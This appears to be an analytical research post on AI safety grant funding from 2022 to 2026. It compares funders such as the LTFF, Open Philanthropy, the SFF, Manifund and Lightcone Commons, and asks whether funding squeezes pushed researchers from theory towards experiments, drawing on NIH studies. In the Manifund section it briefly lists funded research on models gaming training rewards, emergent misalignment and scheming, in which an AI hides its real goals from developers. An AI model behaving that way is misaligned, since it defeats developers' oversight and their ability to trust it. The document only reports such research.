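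Habryka believes that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He made this argument in a podcast interview, which the hosts summarised in Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). In his account, a project had to be good and its reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

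The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own, but it sent a written response instead. Habryka also ran an organisation that had lost funding, and he had told Moskovitz that he considered the two funders' combined grants quite bad for the world. His account deserves some caution, though Moskovitz's own comments support part of it. (Moskovitz later deleted his account, so the comments now appear as anonymous, but the replies usually make clear which are his.)

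Habryka suggested that the foundation was avoiding damage to its reputation, as well as "weird" work that might cause it other problems. Moskovitz first called this basically right and added that the problems also affected effective altruism. He took the comment back after readers understood him to mean publicity alone. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all more limited than money, and that every area used up some of them. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it.

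One reader noted that hostile press coverage had focused on FTX and AI risk, while most of the areas Good Ventures was leaving had attracted very little. These were strange cuts to make if the foundation only wanted better publicity. Moskovitz answered that doing less would still attract less criticism. He also said he had chosen areas that combined weak conviction with a high potential for trouble, so reputation was probably one reason among several. The announcement also mentioned how strongly the leaders believed in each strategy, so it is unfair to dismiss the shortage of time as a pretext.

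More importantly for researchers, Habryka also thought the new policy was closer to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions than to a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone had become ineligible even though it worked on AI safety, which remained a priority. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge such groups by their effect on AI risk.

Moskovitz largely accepted the description and defended the policy. He said he felt responsible for every grantee but couldn't know them all. He also said that trying to make finer distinctions hadn't worked, and that he had disagreed with too many results to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He no longer wanted responsibility for the rationalist community, even if funding it seemed likely to do good on balance. He accepted Habryka's report that the decisions had made people at Open Philanthropy more cautious, but said he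 hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. Both men agreed that the policy would exclude some worthwhile work, but they disagreed about whether a donor should accept that.

Berger said his staff had always needed approval for grants and would now face somewhat more constraints, which they would probably judge differently. Habryka predicted that the staff would be unable to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was non-trivial, but considered it a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge".

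### AI safety spending grew quickly

Total funding for AI safety rose despite any losses the exit caused particular groups. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the month EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure, it committed $352 million, about ten times what the LTFF gave away over its lifetime.

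The budget for technical research was much smaller in the year of the exit. Berger put it at roughly $50 million in 2024, while the technical team spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. He later said that spending had been too slow, because senior staff were hard to hire, the results of earlier grants had been disappointing, and Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that AI progress was making technical research more useful. An alignment researcher who found Open Philanthropy hard to approach in 2024 may have had trouble because its team was small, rather than because of Moskovitz's decision. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited technical proposals, with at least $40 million to spend.

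Most of the growth came through organisations. Coefficient Giving's examples include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. They also include $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, so the money wasn't limited to experiments on current models.

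Its grants grew in both number and size. The *ai safety funder bulletin* counts 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025, compared with the 53 that McAleese counted for 2022. The average grant rose from about $1.3 million to about $1.8 million, although the two counts may define AI safety differently. Coefficient Giving said that its main constraint was now staff time. If McAleese is right about the effort of checking applications, that constraint puts small requests at a disadvantage.

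## Where else could independent researchers turn, and what did those funders want?

Small applicants had even less chance of reaching Open Philanthropy in 2023 than they did later. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. Independent researchers whom the LTFF turned down needed another funder that would consider requests for a few months' stipend. Several such funders had just opened, but they soon had far more applicants than they could support.

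### Two new funders in 2023

Lightcone launched Lightspeed Grants in the summer of 2023. Individuals, non-profits and projects without a sponsoring charity could apply, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*, and Hack Club Bank could act as the sponsor if a grant needed one. About five evaluators judged the applications. Jaan Tallinn, already the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was the primary funder.

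The round attracted about 600 requests, nearly seven times as many as the LTFF received in an average month in early 2023. Applicants asked for about $150 million by default and $350 million at most. Many requests were probably weak, so Habryka's assessment is a better guide to the shortage. He found between $15 million and $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at the LTFF and the SFF, and thought he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He guessed the round would distribute between $5 million and $10 million, and even the higher amount would have paid for only half to two-thirds of the grants he had already found.

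The Nonlinear Network, another new source of AI safety grants, received about 500 applications and also had little money to give. Some people presumably applied to both, so the two totals can't be added to count researchers in need. Lightspeed considered anything meant to improve the long-term future, while Nonlinear concentrated on AI, and neither funder's scope favoured experiments over theory.

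John Wentworth, a theoretical researcher funded by grants, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers had complained for years of too few good projects, but in the previous month or two had begun to complain of too little money. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, and part of it came from the Lightspeed round itself. But the LTFF was running out of money in the same weeks, so applicants who tried several funders were likely to face the same shortage at each.

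### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp offers collaborators and experience instead of a stipend. Its research leads propose projects, and the camp recruits people to work on them part-time and online. In early 2024 its organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, warned that they might not have the money to run it again.

The camp was unusually open about research topics. Each organiser chose projects for a separate stream, and most projects were in Linsefors's. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it would reduce risk and limited potential for harm. She believed the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, and that people would only find it by following their own ideas. Ellen thought aligning a highly capable AI was impossible, so he accepted only projects that aimed to stop AI progress.

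Funders may have refused for reasons other than a shortage of money. One critic thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that they had a good reason, and doubted Ellen's ability to tell sound research from crankery. Former participants defended the camp. One, who later worked at the research organisation Apollo, gave €5,000 and said he might never have entered the field without the camp. Another estimated that it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, though he thought it was less useful to each participant.

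The camp survived and ran again in early 2025. Its difficulties are weak evidence about the kind of research funders wanted, because the objections concerned one organiser's judgement and the average quality of the projects. Closure would have mattered most to people who didn't yet have the track record a small grantmaker would want.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The SFF had much more money. Its evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to an applicant. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever each considers most valuable at that point. An unusual project can therefore get funded if one recommender strongly supports it, even if the others don't care for it. Donors can simulate the results of trusting different recommenders before they decide.

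In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $29.4 million, or 86 per cent, went to organisations working on AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, other global catastrophic risks about $0.2 million, and everything else, including mathematics and forecasting, about $2.1 million. This breakdown is an estimate based on sorting 89 organisations by their recent work, and it doesn't separate alignment research from AI policy.

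Tallinn's published priorities suggest that alignment research had to share that money with many other kinds of work. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, told prospective applicants that Tallinn wants to fund restrictions on AI, such as limits on training runs and a global off switch, as well as constructive work, such as AI systems with quantitative safety guidelines that people can read and check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes two further tracks, one for work on freedom and one for work on fairness. The 2026 round was expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

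The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender several times, said he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but saw plenty by 2024. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he wrote that many good applicants were growing beyond the fund's ability to support them. His list of recommended charities had a separate category for mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations, so at least one recommender took theoretical work seriously. But the fund's 2025 money went to organisations, so a person working alone would benefit mainly if one of them offered a job, a fellowship or a desk.

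### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who can fund projects without a committee's approval. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Organisations received the largest sums, including $365,000 for Forethought, which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. But regrantors also funded one person's three-month move into safety research ($32,000) and another's general career support ($38,000).

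Theoretical projects were few, but some received substantial grants. Three regrantors gave $80,000 to a team studying acausal interactions, in which agents take account of each other's reasoning without communicating. Thomas Larsen provided half of that and gave another $40,000 to *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a project on the part of an AI system that represents its surroundings. Smaller grants went to a project on virtue ethics and training dynamics ($10,000) and to a residency for a school of thought called groundless alignment ($15,000). Including a conceptual seminar and the interdisciplinary research programme PIBBSS, theoretical and conceptual work received about $175,000, less than a tenth of the total. This is a rough count based largely on project titles.

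Roughly thirty grants paid for experiments on current models or for software to study them. Neel Nanda gave $19,000 for research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's apparently unrelated output, and $8,000 for work on preventing models from gaming their training rewards. Marius Hobbhahn spent $7,000 on a study of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in other ways. Theory received about a tenth of the total, and much of the rest went to journalism, films, community projects and organisations rather than to experiments.

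The regrantors' comments help explain these choices. Manifund quotes Hobbhahn as saying he had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers. Theorists would have had a better chance with Larsen. Experimenters had more regrantors to try, but many of the grants were too small to live on for long.

Some of the money also reached newcomers through intermediaries. Apart Research, which helps people in more than 26 countries publish their first AI safety work, warned that its funding would end in June 2025. Regrantors provided $115,000 of the $135,000 it raised on the site. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of this because he thought hands-on experiments were probably the best way to interest people in AI safety. He had also funded the groundless alignment residency, so he supported theory as well as experiments.

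### Larger calls for research

Open Philanthropy's call for technical proposals in early 2025 had at least twenty times Manifund's budget, and independent researchers could apply. It listed 21 research areas, most of them about testing language models or examining their internals. The two plainly theoretical areas were inductive biases, which are the tendencies that make training settle on some solutions and not others, and conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI.

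A looser count adds two more areas. One was using a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe, which involves a lot of mathematics. The other invited new approaches to aligning superintelligence, so a proposal in agent foundations might have fitted there, although agent foundations had no heading of its own. Even on this count, fewer than a fifth of the areas were theoretical. Applicants could see from the headings what Open Philanthropy was looking for, although the number of headings didn't determine how much money each area received.

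The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created, welcomed theory more explicitly. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among the project's fields. OpenAI, a donor, said it was important to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped improving. It also said its money would not affect which projects were selected.

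The project had £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and then announced its first 60 grantees. At most 7.5 per cent of applications had succeeded by then, compared with the 19.3 per cent the LTFF reported for 2023–24.

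OpenAI used "independent" to mean research done outside the leading AI companies. A university professor would count, and the institute's figures list applicants by institution. The project was therefore a large new source of money for theoretical alignment research, but its typical applicant wasn't a mathematician with no employer. Someone in that position might do better by joining a university group that had won a grant.

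### Smaller programmes in 2026

By the time the LTFF closed in 2026, several other programmes offered sums of a similar size. In July, *Open Thread 441*, on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, advertised a $1 million round at grantmaking.ai, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects to reduce existential risk from AI. Applicants could post their plans publicly for others in the field to comment on, which might help someone without a well-known referee.

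Some offers were much more useful to experimenters. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) promised up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Suggested topics included why alignment fails and how to measure risk. Credits reduce the cost of an experiment but don't cover living expenses, and they are of little use to someone writing proofs.

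The Foresight Institute offers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. According to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, it gives priority to projects that make heavy use of AI and whose members want to work at a hub in person. A theorist could use the office, but would have to live nearby and might struggle to present the work as AI-first.

### Lightcone Commons

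Lightcone Commons, the platform that took most of the LTFF's remaining balance, brings many funders into one round. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka explained that each evaluator ranks projects in the order they should receive money, moving to the next project once another dollar would do more good there. Funders can rank projects themselves or rank evaluators and follow the recommendations of those they trust.

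When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a researcher up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. The first funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the second pays the other $25,000 plus the remaining $50,000. Nobody can veto another funder's grant. A researcher therefore needs one evaluator who ranks the project highly and at least one funder who trusts that evaluator.

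At the LTFF, doubtful scores from colleagues could block a project that one manager strongly favoured. Lightcone Commons makes it easier to fund projects that divide experts, which may help theoretical research that only a few people feel able to judge. However, its evaluators don't have to read every application, so a project can also fail because nobody with the right expertise reads it.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. The tentative pledges came to a little over $24 million:

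| Funder | Pledge for the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million between them |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund) | about $2 million |
| Two smaller named donors | about $300,000 between them |

Each funder keeps control of its own money and can exclude any type of recipient, so Moskovitz's pledge doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind about the areas Good Ventures left in 2024. The first round has since ended, and Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* says the grants have been decided.

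Individuals can apply to Lightcone Commons from most countries, and its *Apply for funding* says the platform will arrange charitable sponsorship if their work qualifies. It also says that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. One commenter in India, who said that working as an independent researcher there was already difficult, asked whether Lightcone could buy research as a commercial service instead of making a charitable grant. Habryka replied that a commercial payment might be much easier and that he would look into it.

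Speed also matters to people who live from one stipend to the next. In the first round, decisions were due about two months after the deadline, and payment up to a month later. In future rounds, Habryka wants people with their own budgets to give most successful applicants part of the money within one or two weeks. If that works, it could replace some of what the LTFF provided at its best.

More money may come from people who work at AI companies. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, writes that he expects share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI to create new donors. Some wealth from the industry already reaches these funds through Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders, according to Shapira. Still, the first round's pledges were far smaller than the billions of dollars EA Funds had mentioned.

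### Different funders, often the same people

Researchers who moved from one small funder to another often met the same people. Habryka assessed applications at the LTFF, ran Lightspeed and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh led the LTFF, runs the ARM Fund and is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator. Nate Soares and Mowshowitz were recommenders for the SFF in 2025 before they became evaluators too. These four were among the seven evaluators Habryka first announced. Tallinn was the main donor to the SFF and Lightspeed and the largest donor in the first Lightcone Commons round.

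A rejection by one fund may have predicted rejection by the next, especially if evaluators doubted the applicant's ability. Habryka judged Lightspeed applications by the standard he had used at the LTFF. Lightcone Commons also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai when the applicants agreed or the platforms shared them. This saved applicants time, but an overlapping group of evaluators saw the same proposals.

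But the same people didn't always choose the same kind of research. Larsen had supported Joseph Bloom's experiments at the LTFF, and as a Manifund regrantor he funded some of the most theoretical work on Manifund's list. Tallinn deliberately recruits recommenders who disagree with one another. How a funder made decisions could matter as much as who its staff were, because a project with one passionate supporter had a better chance with a regrantor than with a committee that averaged scores.

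The size of the grants and the type of recipient varied more clearly than the funders' opinions about theory:

| Source | Grant size | Recipients or applicants | Place for theoretical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund, 2025–26 | about $14,000 on average | individuals and organisations | less than a tenth of the money |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | up to $50,000 in credits | researchers who train open-weight models | very little |
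| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | about $386,000 on average | 89 organisations | no figure |
| Alignment Project, first round | usually £50,000 to £1 million | applicants from 466 institutions | explicitly invited |

Independent experimenters had a better chance than theorists of staying independent. If the LTFF rejected them, they could seek small grants from several regrantors, free computing power, or Open Philanthropy funding for one of the many topics on its list. Theorists had fewer obvious places to apply as individuals and depended more on finding someone like Larsen. The largest programme that openly asked for mathematics mostly attracted people who already had an institution, so a theorist could gain access to more money by finding an employer than by changing topic.

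## What could a funding squeeze reveal about why researchers choose their topics?

Funding for alignment researchers changed after 2022, but language models also improved quickly, and people could test ideas on them that they had previously only been able to discuss. Either change could have influenced which topics researchers chose. A funding squeeze might help to separate the two influences, because it threatened some researchers' incomes while everyone could see the same models.

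If researchers moved to prosaic work because of what they learned from language models, people without institutional money should have moved too, since anyone could try ChatGPT or read about it. If researchers moved because experiments led to grants and jobs, people outside the reach of funders and employers should have moved less.

### What to expect from each group

| Group | If researchers followed evidence | If researchers followed money and jobs |
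|---|---|---|
| Institutional researchers | Move towards experiments | Move most, if employers and their funders want experiments |
| Independent researchers on grants | Move about as much | Move if small grantmakers prefer experiments, especially applicants near the funding bar |
| People with no research income | Move about as much, if they can afford to run experiments | Move least, unless they want a grant or a job |

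People with no research income matter most for the comparison, but many of them still have financial reasons to change topic. Someone who works on alignment in the evenings may hope to join an AI company, and an experiment on a language model may be a good way to get noticed. The people with the least to gain financially from switching live on savings or a secure job elsewhere and don't plan to apply for anything. But they may also be unusually attached to their own ideas, since they pursue them without pay. If they stayed with theory, the reason could be that attachment or the lack of a financial incentive to move.

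Two people can also draw opposite conclusions about what to work on from the same evidence. After using ChatGPT, one mathematician might decide that advanced AI will resemble language models and start running experiments. Another might agree but notice that companies were already hiring people to run them, and conclude that one more theorist would be more useful. So independents could have chosen different topics from institutional researchers even if both groups responded to evidence and neither cared about money.

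The timing of topic changes may help show whether money or evidence drove them. If money did, researchers should have switched when their own funding was at risk, and some might have switched back when it recovered. For LTFF applicants, the risk was greatest when the funding bar peaked in about September 2023. Researchers responding to evidence should have switched as new models came out, and kept doing so after funding recovered. But a theorist who had spent a year learning to run experiments might not go back to theory, even if they had originally switched because of funding.

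### Why the comparison is hard to trust

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) explains what makes a change in funding a good test of its effects. The change should surprise scientists, start on a clear date, and affect a specific area of research. Ideally, it affects different projects at different times, so that economists can distinguish its effects from those of other events that year. They also need a similar field that the change didn't affect. The FTX collapse was a surprise with a clear date, but it reduced the money available for all kinds of AI safety work. ChatGPT came out nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and there was no second alignment field that experienced ChatGPT's release without the funding squeeze.

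Stipends ended at different times, which could help partly separate the effect of funding from the effect of ChatGPT's release. Two similar theorists, one funded until January 2023 and the other until 2024, would have seen ChatGPT on the same day, but only the first would have had to persuade a funder soon. If theorists whose funding ended sooner moved to experiments earlier, money would be the likelier reason. However, grantmakers may give longer grants to people they trust, and there may be too few theorists for a reliable comparison.

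Researchers without an employer can also be influenced by funders' opinions. Small grantmakers shared evaluators and some of Open Philanthropy's money, so grantees and institutional researchers might have changed topics at the same time because the same people were paying both. The funders may themselves have been responding to evidence. If new models convince a funder that experiments have become more useful, the funder may pay for more of them, and that money can lead a grantee to change topics.

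Experiments also became cheaper as companies released better models for anyone to download. That could have moved unpaid researchers towards prosaic work even if their beliefs and career plans stayed the same. But an unpaid researcher who was convinced by the evidence might have stayed with theory because they still couldn't afford the computing power for a serious experiment. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the evidence hadn't persuaded them.

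### How the mix can change when nobody switches

People who leave the field are also a problem, because they are missing from any later count of independent researchers. In a hypothetical group of 100 independent researchers, 40 do theory and 60 run experiments. After a funding squeeze, half of the theorists and a quarter of the experimenters leave.

| | Before | Left | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 40 | 20 | 20 |
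| Experiments | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Share doing experiments | 60% | | 69% |

The experimental share rises from 60 to 69 per cent, although nobody has changed topic and there are fewer experimenters than before. If nobody joins the field or switches topic, the share rises whenever theorists leave at a higher rate than experimenters.

Switching topics could produce the same percentage. If nobody left and nine theorists became experimenters, 69 of the 100 people would be running experiments. Anyone who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell whether nine researchers had changed topics or 35 had left.

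Departures can also hide changes of topic. Suppose ten of the 40 theorists take up experiments, making 70 experimenters, and AI companies then hire 25 of them. That leaves 45 experimenters and 30 theorists, so the experimental share is still 60 per cent even though a quarter of the theorists changed topic. This is realistic because experimenters may find it easier than theorists to get jobs at AI companies.

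Newcomers complicate the count further. If 35 people replaced those who left in the first example and 28 of them ran experiments, the share running experiments would reach 73 per cent. The increase would reflect what the new people chose to study, and might be weak evidence of how the squeeze affected existing researchers.

### Records that would separate switching from exit

The most useful record would start with everyone working independently in mid-2022, including people whose grant applications had failed. It would list each person's topic, source of income and the date their money ran out, with updates every six months. It would also record where people went when they left. A theorist who leaves to run experiments at an AI company has also changed topic, which is much better evidence that jobs influence topic choice than a theorist leaving to become a schoolteacher.

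Grantmakers already have some of this information. For example, an application that scored 2.7 at the LTFF would have passed in spring 2023 but failed that August. Comparing what such applicants did over the next two years could show the effect of losing a grant. The second rise in the bar also came long enough after ChatGPT's release that the effects of the two would be easier to separate. The comparison would be imperfect because scores were rough and grants were delayed, but applicants just above and just below the bar should be more alike than researchers with and without salaries. An outsider would need the fund's list of rejected applicants to do this.

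Without such records for alignment, the closest evidence comes from economists who study how other scientists respond to money.

### How much does it cost to change a scientist's direction?

If changing topic is difficult, a squeeze may affect the mix of topics mostly because some people leave and others arrive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how hard it is to change topic for biomedical scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside money for topics it chooses, such as brain tumours in children. The calls for proposals on these chosen topics that Myers studied typically offered $2 million to $3 million. He compared each call with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who decided to apply.

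His measure of similarity came from an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents, *a* and *b*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

The sum covers every topic *j*, and the weight *w*(*j*, *a*) is the importance of that topic in document *a*. The weight rises with how often the document uses the topic and falls with the square root of how common the topic is across all documents. Two papers that repeatedly discuss the same rare virus therefore get a higher score than two that share only common topics.

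Myers found that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their previous work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of Myers's paper, which put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is quite a small change. Myers gave the example of a scientist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Possible next projects included a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, with about one standard deviation between each project and the next.

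Scientists would expect more money for a larger change in their work. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that they would expect roughly $4 million for a 30 per cent change, more than the NIH awards through any of its common grant types. He also compared funded and unfunded applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. The funded applicants published more, and their work was closer to what the NIH had requested, but both effects faded after four or five years.

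The amount on offer mattered less to scientists deciding whether to apply for funding than whether the work was familiar. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists were far more likely to apply when a call closely matched their past research. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

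The dollar figures can't apply directly to somebody living on a six-month stipend. An NIH scientist can usually ignore a call for proposals and keep a laboratory, a salary and other grants. Changing direction may also require new equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. An independent theorist has no laboratory to rebuild and may need the next $30,000 to pay the rent, so a small grant could influence that person much more than the same amount would influence a biologist with a secure job.

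But Myers attributes some of the difficulty of switching topics to specialised knowledge and personal preferences, which theorists have too. Moving from agent foundations to experiments on language models is probably a bigger change than moving from one vaccine to another. The threat of losing a stipend might make a theorist want to switch, but it wouldn't pay for the months of learning that switching requires.

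### Who leaves when funding is late?

A short gap in funding can make people leave research. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied university laboratories whose main NIH grants had expired. They included only grants that the agency eventually renewed, so they could study delays separately from rejections. About a fifth of the renewals arrived more than 30 days late, and half of those delays lasted 88 days or more.

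To find out what happened to the staff, they linked the universities' payment records to tax, census and publication data. The data covered about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with one main grant, and about 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories with several. They then compared how careers changed after a funding delay with how they changed in laboratories whose money arrived on time.

In laboratories with one main grant, a funding delay made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 per cent. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but professors showed no effect. About half of the additional people without US jobs had left the country, and most published less afterwards. The earnings of staff who kept working in the United States fell by 20 per cent compared with those of colleagues whose funding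 had continued. Delays had no measurable effect on staff in laboratories with several main grants.

Tham and colleagues also found that delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head described a technician who looked for another job because of the uncertainty and had already started it when the money arrived. The pauses and unanswered emails at the LTFF therefore look more serious than their length suggests. The 2025 pause alone could hold up an application for almost twelve weeks, about as long as the typical late NIH renewal.

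Independent grantees resemble the staff of a laboratory with one grant, except that they have no professor or university to help them through a gap in funding. Many also faced rejection in 2023, which is worse than a delay. A theorist without funding can keep working on a proof in the evenings, but a laboratory technician can't continue an experiment at home. Experimenters with good programming skills may also find well-paid jobs more easily than theorists. Gaps in funding could therefore remove experimenters faster than theorists, the reverse of the first invented example.

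Tham and colleagues also did not measure whether people who stayed in research changed topic. Their study is much better evidence that funding gaps cause people to leave research than that they cause people to change topic.

### What happened when US stem-cell research lost support?

Furman and colleagues studied a case where the government restricted money for one kind of research. In August 2001, the Bush administration agreed to fund research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists generally considered newer lines more promising, and could still study them with private or state money if they kept that work separate from federally funded research.

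The researchers started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them. For comparison, they used research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had major breakthroughs in 1998, but the restrictions applied only to stem cells, and laboratories couldn't easily move between them. In simplified form, the comparison was:

(change in US stem-cell citations ÷ change in foreign stem-cell citations) ÷ (change in US RNA citations ÷ change in foreign RNA citations)

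Each change is the number of citations after the policy divided by the number before it. A result of 1 would mean American stem-cell research had kept pace, after allowing for the general growth of science abroad. The full model also adjusted for each paper's age and the year of the citation.

American stem-cell research was about 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, but only 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically detectable. The average decline was about 33 per cent at the top 25 universities and 46 per cent elsewhere, and the top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Furman and colleagues think the top universities were better at raising private money. Harvard's stem-cell institute had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues also held up well after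 2001, perhaps because their partners had easier access to money and cells.

These results suggest that losing funding can reduce work on a topic even when scientists still believe in it, and that researchers with other support will eventually return to the work they prefer. Uncertainty about the policy may have caused some of the early decline, since it began in the year the government was still deciding what to do.

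The government had singled out one type of research material, whereas the LTFF raised its bar for every topic. Stem-cell scientists at universities could also keep their salaries while they looked for private donors. A grantee whose stipend ends in six months can't wait two or three years for an alternative. In that respect, independents may be more like scientists at the less prestigious institutions, whose work hadn't fully recovered by 2007.

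Furman and colleagues also warn that counting citations is a poor way to find people who have moved to an unrelated field. If an agent foundations researcher stopped citing earlier work in the area, citations alone wouldn't show whether they had started studying language models or taken a job in a bank.

Scientists may be able to replace a lost grant more easily than the decline in stem-cell research suggests. Jacob and Lefgren studied NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) and found that winning a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7 per cent increase. They thought this could be because scientists compete for money from many sources and can often replace a grant they lose. Independent alignment researchers had fewer alternatives in 2023, when several small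 grantmakers ran short at the same time.

### Do short grants discourage unusual research?

A squeeze could also change researchers' topics by making them look for quick results, even if funders had no preference for experiments. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists. The private Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gave scientists long-term support and tolerated early failure. NIH grants had shorter review cycles, more definite targets and less forgiving renewal rules.

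The working paper's sample included 73 scientists whom HHMI began supporting between 1993 and 1995, according to a summary in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The economists followed them through 2006 and compared how their work changed over time with how the work of similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants changed, giving more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into more novel areas. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers need time to experiment and need to believe that nobody will punish them for short-term failures.

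The comparison is careful, but HHMI chose its scientists and may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Weighting can correct for differences in their past records, but not for unrecorded plans. The scientists were also already well regarded, while many first-time alignment grantees have little record. A newcomer might use several years of freedom badly, so the results don't establish that the LTFF should have made fewer, longer grants.

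The main NIH research grant usually lasts four or five years, so even the scientists with "short" funding had far more time than most independent alignment researchers. If the next funder takes three months to decide and pay, someone with six months of money may have only about three months to produce something worth showing before applying again. A small experiment on an existing model may fit into that time more easily than a new mathematical theory, though a theorist could write a short conceptual essay and leave the harder problem for later.

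## Which proposals lost out when grant money was short?

If funders preferred quick experiments, theoretical proposals should have been among the first to fail when the LTFF raised its bar. The fund doesn't publish the applications it rejects, but between August 2023 and December 2024 it released three lists of lightly fictionalised ones. It also published one-line summaries of most of the grants it made from January 2022 to April 2023, so readers can count the topics it funded.

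The same rule can sort both kinds of record. A project is theoretical if its description is mainly about mathematics, formal models or conceptual analysis. It is experimental if the researcher would build, train, test or interpret machine-learning systems. A third group, training, covers courses, career changes and degrees with no stated research topic. Projects with no clear method, or with an even mix of theory and experiment, go into a fourth group. The count excludes governance, biosecurity, events, organisations, and grants that pay only for travel or equipment.

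### The August 2023 ranking

The first list came from the ranking of applications that Caleb Parikh had used to estimate the cost of each funding bar. He grouped the applications by how much money the Long-Term Future Fund would have to raise before it reached them. He and Linchuan Zhang then picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them so that nobody could recognise the applicants. Each group contains only projects that the fund probably couldn't have afforded at the previous funding level. With $1.2 million, for example, the fund would have paid for everything in the first two groups and $200,000 worth of the third.

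The table shows the technical projects whose descriptions are clear enough to sort.

| Six-month budget | Project | Cost | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A theoretical computer scientist looks for new ways in which AI systems that outperform humans at narrow tasks can fail | $55,000 | Experimental |
| $1 million | A machine-learning PhD develops a new interpretability method using language models | $120,000 | Experimental |
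| $1 million | A physics PhD student moves into AI safety | $7,500 | Training |
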